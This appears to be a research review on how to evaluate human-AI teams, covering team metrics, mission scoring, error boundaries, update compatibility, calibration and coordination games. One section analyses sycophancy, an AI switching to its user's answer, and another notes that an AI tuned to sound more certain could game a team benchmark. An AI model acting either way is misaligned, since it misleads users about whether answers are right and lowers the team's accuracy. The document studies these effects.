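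A team can score higher or lower than the AI does alone. In *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o usually scored below the model's own free-text score, while people with Llama often scored above Llama's. Evaluators can make the AI's score more informative by testing it the way people will use it. Allowing free-text answers in *ChatBench* halved the prediction error with almost no extra work. A sensible next step would be to give the AI the incomplete questions that real users wrote, to see how often it notices that something is missing.

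When the concern is misuse, a high score is a reason to run a human trial, because it shows that the model has knowledge someone could extract. If the trial finds no significant gain, the evaluator still has to consider how large an effect it could have detected, how skilled its participants were and how old its models are. Hong and colleagues' trial does not rule out a substantial benefit, even from mid-2025 models.

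## How do evaluation frameworks measure a team's results?

Evaluation frameworks usually score how well a team does its task, and add process measures such as workload, trust and communication. The score depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each achievement. Process measures can substitute for the score only if they predict it, and there is little evidence that they do.

### Metrics from robotics and military research

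Researchers in robotics and defence measured teams of people and machines well before chatbots became common. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of teams that search for targets, dispose of explosives, watch an area or care for patients. They found more than 100 metrics and selected ten they thought would suit all these kinds of work.

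| Member | Selected metrics |
|---|---|
| Human | Judgement, attention, mental effort, errors |
| Machine | Demand on the operator's attention, current state (such as idle or executing a plan), errors |
| Team | Productive time, cohesion, human interventions |

The machine's demand on attention is a typical example. Let IE be the time a person spends dealing with a robot, and NT the time the robot can then work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Then

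attention demand = IE / (IE + NT).

If a drone needs one minute of instructions for every four minutes it can fly by itself, its attention demand is 0.2. The inverse of this number, called fan-out, suggests that one operator could manage about five such drones.

None of the ten metrics that Damacharla and colleagues selected directly measures a team's results. The closest is productive time, which counts the time that the machine and the people spend operating and excludes planning, rerouting and delays. But a rescue team could spend 90% of its time operating and still search the wrong building. Damacharla and colleagues also found a metric for the share of assigned tasks that a team completes, but it isn't among their ten. They suggest combining the selected metrics into a weighted score for each application.

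The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of experts wrote largely with military uses in mind, focuses more on results. The committee considers a team effective if it performs better than either member would alone, which it calls synergy. The committee also wants evaluators to test teams in the settings where those teams will work. It cites an AI that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the obstacles only when they went to the clinics.

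The committee also recommends testing teams at and beyond the limits of what the AI can do, because a team can average well on routine cases and still respond disastrously to a rare one. One method is to disturb a simulated mission and record how the people and machines behave before, during and after the disturbance. The committee called such work promising but found little guidance for evaluators.

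Simulated missions have also received less attention than metrics. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared 12 earlier reviews of the field. They judged that none fully covered testbeds, the environments in which researchers try out a team, and that only three covered them in part.

### How a mission score is made

A mission with several goals needs a rule for adding up the results. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) gives its rule in full. In the study, 60 people played a reconnaissance game, each flying one aircraft while a rule-based AI flew another. In four-minute rounds, the two searched a map, identified targets as hostile or neutral, and identified the hostile targets' weapons. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within its range and risk damage. Each aircraft started with 10 health points, and the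 AI's was harder to damage.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Each target identified | +10 |
| Each weapon identified | +5 |
| Each health point the human had left | +70 |
| Each second left | +15 |
| Human's aircraft destroyed | −400 |
| AI's aircraft destroyed | −300 |

A team earned points for time only if it had identified every target and weapon, so it couldn't gain by skipping a few targets and finishing early. But it could trade health for time, since one health point was worth as much as 4.7 seconds.

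To see how much the weights matter, consider two invented teams on a map with 60 targets and 20 weapons:

| | Cautious team | Bold team |
|---|---|---|
| Targets identified | 60 (600 points) | 60 (600 points) |
| Weapons identified | 10 (50 points) | 20 (100 points) |
| Health left | 10 (700 points) | 4 (280 points) |
| Seconds left | 0 | 30 (450 points) |
| Total | 1,350 | 1,430 |

The bold team wins by 80 points. If each second were worth 10 points instead of 15, it would score 1,280 and lose by 70, with no change in how either team flew.

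Choosing the weights means deciding what the mission is for. These weights were reasonable for a game, but a real air force might choose others. The game valued a weapon's location half as much as a target's, but a commander who planned to send more aircraft through the area would probably value it more. The penalty for losing the human's aircraft was only a third larger than for losing the AI's, which few commanders would accept with a pilot on board. An evaluator can make such a score more useful by publishing its parts as well as the total, and by checking whether the same team wins under other plausible weights.

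### What the reconnaissance study found

Bowers and colleagues compared ways to prepare people to work with an AI, using three groups of 20 participants. One group read a six-page description of the AI, based on the "model cards" that developers use to document machine-learning models. The description covered how the AI chose its targets and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Another group flew a practice round with the AI. The control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four scored rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the AI would do in various situations.

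| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Average quiz score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The groups did not differ significantly in mission or quiz scores, but they played differently. People who had read the document or practised with the AI were more likely to order it to identify weapons (p = 0.021), which was sensible because the AI's aircraft could take more damage. The control group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds.

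Many people who had read the document took this strategy too far and left all the dangerous work to the AI. They typically scored about 1,300, with 600 points for the targets and 700 for full health. But the AI couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself, so they gave up the time bonus, which reached 1,260 points for a team that finished 84 seconds early. The best players took some risks themselves and earned both bonuses. Many others who tried this lost more points from damage than they gained by finishing early. If each second saved had earned fewer points, cautious teams would have given up less, and the document might have looked like the best preparation.

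The study was also too small to rule out a real difference between the groups. With 20 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also didn't compare the teams with the person or the AI flying alone, so the scores can't show augmentation or synergy.

### Do process measures predict results?

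Evaluators can often collect process measures sooner or more cheaply than results. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains two properties that any such measure needs: reliability, which means that it gives consistent results, and validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A measure that stands in for a team's result also needs predictive validity, which means that teams that do well on it tend to do well on the task.

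A process measure doesn't help much in choosing between teams unless it correlates quite strongly with their results. Suppose an evaluator picks whichever of two teams scores higher on a process measure, and both the measure and the result follow normal curves. With a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator picks the team with the better result about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 67%, and a correlation of about 0.7 raises it to 75%.

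Few commonly used measures have shown a strong relationship with team performance. Damacharla and colleagues considered trust and fatigue important but left both out of their ten metrics because they found no solid objective way to measure either and no strong correlation between the measurements and team performance. Physiological tests of mental effort, such as brain recordings and eye tracking, distinguished easy tasks from demanding ones but didn't consistently predict efficiency. The reviewers therefore recommend these tests only for reducing workload while a team is being designed.

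Cohesion, the tendency of a group to stay united in pursuit of its goals, has a better record, but the evidence comes from human teams. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, and Damacharla and colleagues say they still need a standard version for teams with machines. Giving the AI the same questionnaire as the people wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a language model's answers to a personality test.

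In the reconnaissance game, process measures were a poor guide to results. The three groups had similar situation awareness, which Bowers and colleagues tested by pausing the game and asking where both aircraft were and how much health they had left. The practice group reported significantly more effort and frustration than the others, yet its average score was no lower. Choosing the least frustrating preparation would therefore have ruled out practice without raising scores. These comparisons are between groups, so a measure could still predict which individuals do well.

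More positive evidence comes from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In its third study, teams of three carried out simulated search-and-rescue missions in the video game *Minecraft*. A medic treated victims, a transporter moved them and an engineer cleared obstacles. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) analysed transcripts of the teams' speech during 222 missions.

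The researchers used a statistical method to group words that tend to occur together into topics. They then sorted the missions into eight clusters by how much the team talked about each of 12 topics. The sorting didn't use the mission scores, but the clusters were related to them (p = 0.0008). In the cluster with the lowest scores, team members were often inactive, and both workload and communication were unbalanced. The researchers could predict a mission's cluster with 47% accuracy from the first tenth of its transcript and with 76% accuracy from the first third.

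What team members say to one another therefore carries information about how well they will do, and some of it is available early. It is harder to tell how much information it carries, because Jalal-Kamali and colleagues don't report what share of the variation in scores the clusters explain, and the 76% is for predicting the cluster, not the score. Practice may account for part of the relationship, since each team did the task twice and 84% of the missions in two of the three weakest clusters were first attempts. But the weakest cluster was split almost evenly between first and second attempts, so practice can't easily explain its low scores.

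Among other process measures in the same data, teams that put in more effort and spoke more words scored higher, but teams with higher measured skill use scored lower. The skill-use finding may be a quirk of the regression, but it shows why evaluators should check a plausible measure against team results before relying on it.

The analysis also left out the study's data on the AI advisers, so it concerns communication between people. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues suggest that an AI could watch for weak teams and step in early, but they didn't test whether this would raise scores. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* reviews team processes that researchers can measure, also with the aim of letting an AI notice problems in time to intervene. Moderate accuracy may be good enough for such warnings if an unnecessary intervention does little harm, but it isn't good enough for deciding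 which of two AI systems to buy.

### Three dimensions and three tiers

Kulveit and colleagues want AI developers to report how well people work with a new model alongside its standalone scores. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so tests of AI against people encourage systems that replace people. They propose measuring teams in three dimensions:

| Dimension | What evaluators would measure |
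|---|---|
| Team task performance | Accuracy, creativity, usefulness and novelty of the results; time and resources; stability across conditions |
| Human-centred outcomes | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Time spent communicating, turn-taking, mutual understanding, responsiveness to the partner, recovery from mistakes |

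Task performance is the team's result, while collaborative fluency consists of process measures. Human-centred outcomes include both results and process measures. Mental effort describes how the team works, but learning can be a goal in its own right. Task performance can be good even when learning is poor, as when a student hands in better essays with an AI and then writes worse ones without it.

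Kulveit and colleagues would emphasize different measures for different kinds of work. For programming with an AI in real time, they would stress smooth turn-taking. If an AI drafts a document and a person edits it later, they would look at the gain in quality and how easy the draft is to revise. For advice on decisions, they would check whether people overrule the AI at the right times. For supervision, they would check whether people catch errors and can keep paying attention. They don't propose numerical weights, so evaluators would still face the problem of the reconnaissance score when one system produces better work and another teaches its users more.

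To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues divide evaluation into three tiers:

1. **Standalone benchmarks** screen an AI for basic capabilities quickly and cheaply.
2. **Surrogates for human teams**, including simulated users, let developers try out ways of working together.
3. **Real participants** test systems that are close to deployment, or establish how well teams do in a new field.

The most obvious objection to human studies is that they are too slow and expensive when new models come out every few months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two models, an evaluator needs about 400 people for each model. A leaderboard of ten models would therefore need about 4,000 people, and about 400 more for each new model. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take only about 64 people per model. Having the same people use several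 models can also reduce the number needed.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share the cost by building common platforms and recruiting people online. They point to LMArena, a website that ranks models by crowdsourced votes, and to the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. LMArena shows that a leaderboard can attract many people, but its users vote for the answer they prefer, which is much quicker than finishing a task, and their votes don't show whether anyone worked better with the model. The tiers are a more convincing reply, since a developer that tests only its release candidates on people needs far fewer studies. But the saving depends on surrogates that resemble real users, and the simulated users in *ChatBench* needed training on human conversations before they were much use.

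Kulveit and colleagues also address the possible objection that people vary too much for a benchmark to give repeatable results. They reply that experimenters in other fields already handle such variation with larger samples, standard procedures and comparisons of the same person under different conditions. They consider people's skill at working with AI an especially important source of variation, since a model could look better just because its testers had more practice. They think measuring this skill would be a good place to start.

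Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers in human-computer interaction already have validated measures of trust, mental effort and shared awareness. But these measures require surveys, trained observers or people who describe their thoughts aloud, which don't suit a leaderboard with hundreds of remote, often anonymous participants. Its organisers would have to infer trust or understanding from logs of what people typed and clicked, and would first have to show that such inferences are valid.

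Kulveit and colleagues expect that popular team benchmarks would give researchers a reason to solve this problem. Such benchmarks might also give developers a reason to game the scores. For example, if a leaderboard rewarded AIs that people rarely correct, a developer could rank higher by making its AI sound more certain. Scoring the finished work would reduce this risk, because a confident wrong answer would then lower the score.

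Kulveit and colleagues have so far only sketched a first benchmark, which would use real problems from public software projects. Some participants would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. The AI would also attempt the problems alone. Evaluators would count the problems solved, check the quality of the code, time the work, and record when people overruled the AI and whether they were right. They would also test people without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything. This design would have all the arms needed to test for synergy, and it would measure learning, which most experiments don't.

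### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson had already made a similar proposal in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025). They call a test in which a person and an AI solve a task together a "centaur evaluation", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. They too want to steer developers towards AI that helps people instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect team tests to produce AI that is better at asking questions, teaching and explaining itself, whereas they describe Haupt and Brynjolfsson as mainly interested in an economy where human labour remains relevant.

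The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page about the same project, *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains how a centaur evaluation works. The evaluation's designers have to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the outcome, including any limits on time and computing. They can also keep transcripts to find out why teams fail.

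The project borrows a formula from economics to describe the results. Let K be the AI's computing budget, L the minutes of human time and Y the team's performance. For AI model i,

Y = fᵢ(K, L).

The person alone scores fᵢ(0, L), the AI alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), and the team scores fᵢ(K, L). The first two scores are the baselines for augmentation and synergy. With this formula, evaluators can also ask how much human time is worth paying for.

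Suppose a person scores 50 after an hour's work alone, and an AI scores 70 alone. With ten minutes of the person's time the team scores 76, and with an hour it scores 78. Both teams have synergy, but each of the first ten minutes adds an average of 0.6 points, and each of the remaining fifty adds only 0.04. An employer would probably want the person to check the AI's work briefly and then do something else. An experiment that tested only the full hour would not show that most of the gain comes in the first ten minutes.

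The formula also suggests a tougher baseline. If an hour of human time costs as much as running the AI ten more times, the employer's alternative to the team may be the AI alone with eleven times the computing budget, fᵢ(11K, 0). A team that beats the AI when both have the same computing budget could still lose when both have the same amount of money to spend.

An evaluator can open an existing benchmark to human-AI teams or create new tasks for them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, created programming tasks. They compared 45 experienced programmers with five language models:

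| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

This is clear synergy on average, but much of it is due to how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They included vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, which they expected the AI to fail on. They kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 examples and several leading models each solved at most one of ten. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar algorithms, and gave credit for speed, so that people would need the AI.

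The tasks were chosen so that the AI would score close to zero alone. The team therefore only had to outperform people working alone, and synergy was hardly more demanding than augmentation. The 12-point gain still shows that the AI helped with problems it could almost never solve by itself, which a standalone benchmark would not have revealed. But the result can't show how common such problems are in a programmer's normal work. As models improve and can solve many of these tasks alone, the evaluators will have to replace the tasks or accept that people add less.

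Evaluators also use the word "synergy" for different comparisons. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* presents a framework for measuring who benefits from AI and on which tasks, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without it. Its summary reports "significant synergy", meaning that people did better with AI than alone, which this report calls augmentation. The framework separates a person's ability from the boost that AI gives them. The most able people did best overall, but less able people gained most. A buyer could use that information to decide which staff should get the AI first, but would still need the AI's solo score to decide whether the work needs staff.

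### Activity and results in software development

Companies that introduce AI to their programmers face the same choice between measuring activity and measuring results. Activity is much easier to count. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

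If activity and releases both start at 100, these figures take activity to 280 and releases to 130, so each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may make the releases better, some may be waiting for review or testing, and some may be code that nobody needed. A count of coding activity doesn't show how much of the code falls into each group, and a manager who relied on it would greatly overestimate how much more software users were getting.

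In a study by He and colleagues (2026), the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, was 2.09 times the baseline. This number measures activity, since reviewers can reject a proposed change and an accepted one may make no difference to users. To find out whether the team's results have improved, a company would have to track how many of the changes it released, how many faults they caused and whether customers used them.

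## Which properties of an AI model make it a partner people can work with?

People work best with an AI that is accurate and makes mistakes they can learn to recognise. Researchers have varied both properties and found that they affect the team's performance. There is less evidence that calibrated confidence, predictable behaviour and the ability to adapt to a partner help the team, though people often say they want a predictable AI teammate.

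### Learning when to overrule an AI

To know when to overrule an AI, a person has to learn its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people do this through a game in which players on Mechanical Turk decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and the player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always found the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

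The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't become good at the task itself. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, using the result the game showed them after every choice. For example, Marvin might fail on every small circle and nothing else. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts Marvin's recommendation earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

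On average, players moved closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. One player first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, most of them before the 45th round, the player worked out that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

With 25 players in each condition, Bansal and colleagues found that simple error boundaries led to higher scores. Players did better when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They did worse when objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

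Random errors also made learning harder. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. That share stayed close to 50% when Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it.

The payoffs may explain part of this failure. When Marvin was never wrong outside the pattern, accepting its answer there earned 4 cents. When it was wrong 15% of the time there, accepting earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had less reason to learn the pattern. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This left about 19 per condition and may have excluded some who tried but couldn't learn.

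*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a similar result in a strategy game. The researchers planted faults in the AI. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault could lure enemies out of that corner and choose better when to use the AI. The review suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may therefore make a better partner. But players who worked out the fault may simply have been better at the game.

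### Can people learn a language model's errors?

A language model's errors are harder to describe than Marvin's, because its tasks don't come with a few visible features such as colour and shape. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) use two measures to decide whether a kind of error is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in that group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 200 errors on a test, including 40 on the test's 60 questions about fractions, that group has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 2.

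Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, which the test's creators had sorted by the skill they required. They looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, and excluded one skill on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who never relied on GPT-4o for that skill would still avoid only about one in nine of its mistakes. If better models generally have more scattered errors, people will find it harder to learn where those models fail.

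Teaching can still help people anticipate a model's errors. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, people who learned the model's failure patterns got better at this, but the team's accuracy showed no such gain. An earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023 improved people's results with an image classifier but not with a language model on MMLU questions. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to solve the problem. In the Marvin game, the compute button removed this difficulty. Outside the game, knowing the error boundary raises accuracy only if the person has a better alternative, such as their own skill, a colleague or another tool.

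People also don't necessarily object to strange errors, such as those a language model can make when it fails on tasks that people find easy but succeeds on tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this puts people off. Its 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

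| Failures out of ten | Average bid | Value of one use, if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is simple arithmetic and doesn't account for participants' skill at writing instructions for the tool, which they may have doubted. Bids fell as failures increased, but by much less than the tool's apparent value. Participants who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw failures on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about how clearly they can see where an AI fails than about whether it fails where a person would. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to notice. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it can't show whether either pattern led to better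 diagrams.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) says that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

### When a better version makes the team worse

An update to an AI can make what people have learned about it untrue. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Unless someone tells her about the change, she may make worse decisions for these patients than before.

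Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects and gets only the 20 blue squares wrong. A player who has learned this computes the answers for the blue squares and accepts Marvin's other 80 answers. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the player doesn't change strategy.

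| Version | Objects Marvin gets wrong | Compatibility | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 blue squares | | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 15 of the blue squares | 80/80 = 1 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update | 15 red circles | 65/80 = 0.81 | $0.20 |

After the incompatible update, the player earns $2.60 from 65 right answers but loses $2.40 on the 15 red circles, leaving only $0.20 even though the AI has improved by five points. After the compatible update, the player loses nothing and could earn up to $3.40 by learning which blue squares Marvin now gets right.

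In the actual experiment, players judged 150 objects, and the update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, as in the example. Compatible updates improved the team's score. Players who received an incompatible update scored lower than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance later stabilised as they learned the new error boundary, so the harm from one update may be temporary. But a developer who updates a model every few months could cause this harm repeatedly, and people who rarely find out whether the AI was right would take much longer to recover.

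Ordinary training doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Such a large increase in data may exaggerate the problem. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for new errors during training:

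total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

A larger λ gives more weight to compatibility. In tests, developers could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

Updates to language models introduce new errors too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small models that anyone can download and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Their share of the old version's right answers is 1 − C. In one negative flip, a version of Alibaba's Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. On a standard programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems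 analyzed, and the new versions failed between 10 and 17 of these. Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the working solutions.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs of a negative flip, so that a system could send risky questions back to the old model or to a person. A model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but no sign worked best everywhere. The study had no human participants, so it shows that language model updates can be incompatible but doesn't measure how much they harm teams.

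### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best partner

Even without an update, the most accurate AI may not produce the best team. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) explain why with a model of a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the problem from scratch. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem takes effort worth λ, and the person then gets it right with probability a. If the AI's confidence is p and the person believes it, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average. Solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

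p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

Suppose the person is always right (a = 1), an error subtracts 1 from the team's score and solving a case subtracts 0.5. The person should then accept any answer in which the AI is at least 75% confident. The table compares two invented AIs on 100 cases each. Both are 90% confident in their "sure" cases. In the others, the first is 70% confident and the second is 50% confident. Each AI's confidence matches how often it is right.

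| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sure cases | 50 (45 right) | 70 (63 right) |
| Unsure cases | 50 (35 right) | 30 (15 right) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Value of the AI alone | 60 | 56 |
| Value of the team | 65 | 71 |

The second AI is less accurate but makes a better partner, because it leaves the person with 30 cases to solve instead of 50. The effort saved on those 20 cases is worth 10, which outweighs the loss of 4 from the two extra errors among the answers the person accepts.

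Bansal and colleagues tried to train classifiers in this way to benefit the team. On one artificial dataset, a classifier lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy but raised the team's average reward per case from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the average reward fell by about 0.02 to 0.08. But the expected reward, which depends on the classifier's stated confidence, usually rose. Bansal and colleagues note this mismatch and consider it a problem for training methods to solve.

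Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Bansal and colleagues for the claim that greater accuracy can reduce a team's benefit because people struggle to predict complex models. That paper can't support this explanation because it represents the human with a formula that always makes the best choice. It proves that a less accurate AI can make a better partner, but its results on real data give little reason to expect that sacrificing accuracy will usually help.

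### Confidence that people can use

The person in this model needs the AI's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. If the second AI were just as accurate but claimed 90% confidence in all 100 cases, the person would accept every answer, and the team's value would fall from 71 to 56.

To be useful, an AI's confidence must be calibrated and also higher on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An AI that is right 78% of the time and always reports 78% confidence is also calibrated, but the person would again accept every answer, for a value of 56. When Yáñez and colleagues combined experts' judgements with those of language models, their formula worked partly because confidence was higher for correct judgements than for incorrect ones.

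People may not be able to use such information as well as a formula does. In the 2024 meta-analysis, confidence figures made no significant difference to synergy. That analysis compared experiments with and without the figures, rather than accurate figures with misleading ones, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from good calibration. Bansal and colleagues also cite research showing that people struggle to interpret probabilities, and even an AI's overall accuracy.

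A warning about a particular kind of case may be easier to use. Such warnings are a coarse form of calibrated confidence, and in the bird experiment they helped people with the two woodpeckers. Chatbots more often express confidence through their wording, which may convince a user even when the confidence is unjustified. Kulveit and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definite answers, so developers have little incentive to make a model admit doubt at the right times.

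### An AI that agrees too easily

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user, can make agreement a poor sign that an answer is right. Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI in 80, and they make their errors independently. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6, so on yes-or-no questions they agree in 62 cases, and the shared answer is right in about 90% of them.

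If the AI is given the person's answer first and switches to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the two agree in 81 cases, but the shared answer is right in only 78% of them. The team's accuracy then falls from 77.5% to about 73.8% if the person follows the AI in three-quarters of the remaining disagreements, whether or not it is right. The AI would still score 80% on a benchmark that gives it only the question, because the loss occurs only when it is also given the person's answer.

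The person in this example does no worse than when working alone, but loses much of the AI's help. The loss would be greater if agreement also made the person stop checking. The person's mistake resembles correlation neglect, because they treat a repetition of their own opinion as independent evidence.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, chatbot users were worse at choosing ideas, which is some indirect evidence from real work that sycophancy can hurt performance. But the experiment didn't vary how readily the chatbot agreed, so sycophancy is only one possible cause. A more direct test would randomly give people a more or less agreeable version of the same model, record their answers before and after they consult it, and score the final answers. User ratings alone could mislead an evaluator, since some users may prefer the more agreeable version.

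### Partners who act at the same time

When people and AI systems act side by side, they have to anticipate each other's next move. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, two good players can still block each other or both fetch the same ingredient.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used the cooking game Overcooked to test a weakness of self-play, a common method in which an AI learns by playing with copies of itself. Such an AI can play very well with a partner that shares its habits but poorly with a person who doesn't. The researchers also trained AIs with partners that imitated human players. Kulveit and colleagues report that AIs trained for cooperative play scored far higher with people than those trained only by self-play.

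Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people playing Hanabi clearly preferred an AI partner that followed fixed rules to one that had learned by playing, although their scores with the two didn't differ significantly. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. One plausible reason for the preference is that people could understand what the rule-based partner's hints meant, though the two AIs also differed in other ways. The preference may matter to an employer whose staff can refuse to use an AI, but it doesn't show that predictability improves team performance.

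Being good at interpreting a partner doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that accurate language models playing Hanabi were all wrong at the same time more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Each team had only models or only people, so the result may not apply to mixed teams.

*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) says that little empirical work had examined how an AI's predictability affects teams, beyond surveys of what people want. The study gave players control over their *Overcooked* partner. During training, the AI received random bonuses and penalties for three actions: delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot and plating food. It also received the current values of these bonuses and penalties as input, so it learned a different style of play for each combination. Players could later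 mark each action as "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage".

McDonald and Gonzalez first had 59 people play with this AI while its controls were hidden and set to neutral. They report that it was a better partner than a self-play AI, perhaps because it had practised with many styles of play. In a second experiment, people judged their partner more effective and more enjoyable when they could control it. These judgements are useful, but the players in Hanabi show why an evaluator shouldn't assume that a partner people like will raise their score.

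An adaptive AI changes its behaviour to suit its partner, but this can make coordination fail when the person adapts too. Suppose a person starts making a lettuce salad while the AI starts a tomato one, and they fail because their recipes don't match. In the next round, each switches to the other's recipe, and they fail again. If one of them had been predictable, the other could have adapted successfully.

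In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train an AI in stages. They first write simple partners that don't respond to anyone, then train a second group of partners to adapt to these. Finally, they train the AI with the second group, so that it learns how a partner may respond to its choices. The earlier partners stay fixed at each stage, which prevents them from developing private signals with the AI that a newcomer wouldn't understand. The resulting AI learned when to wait and when to take the lead.

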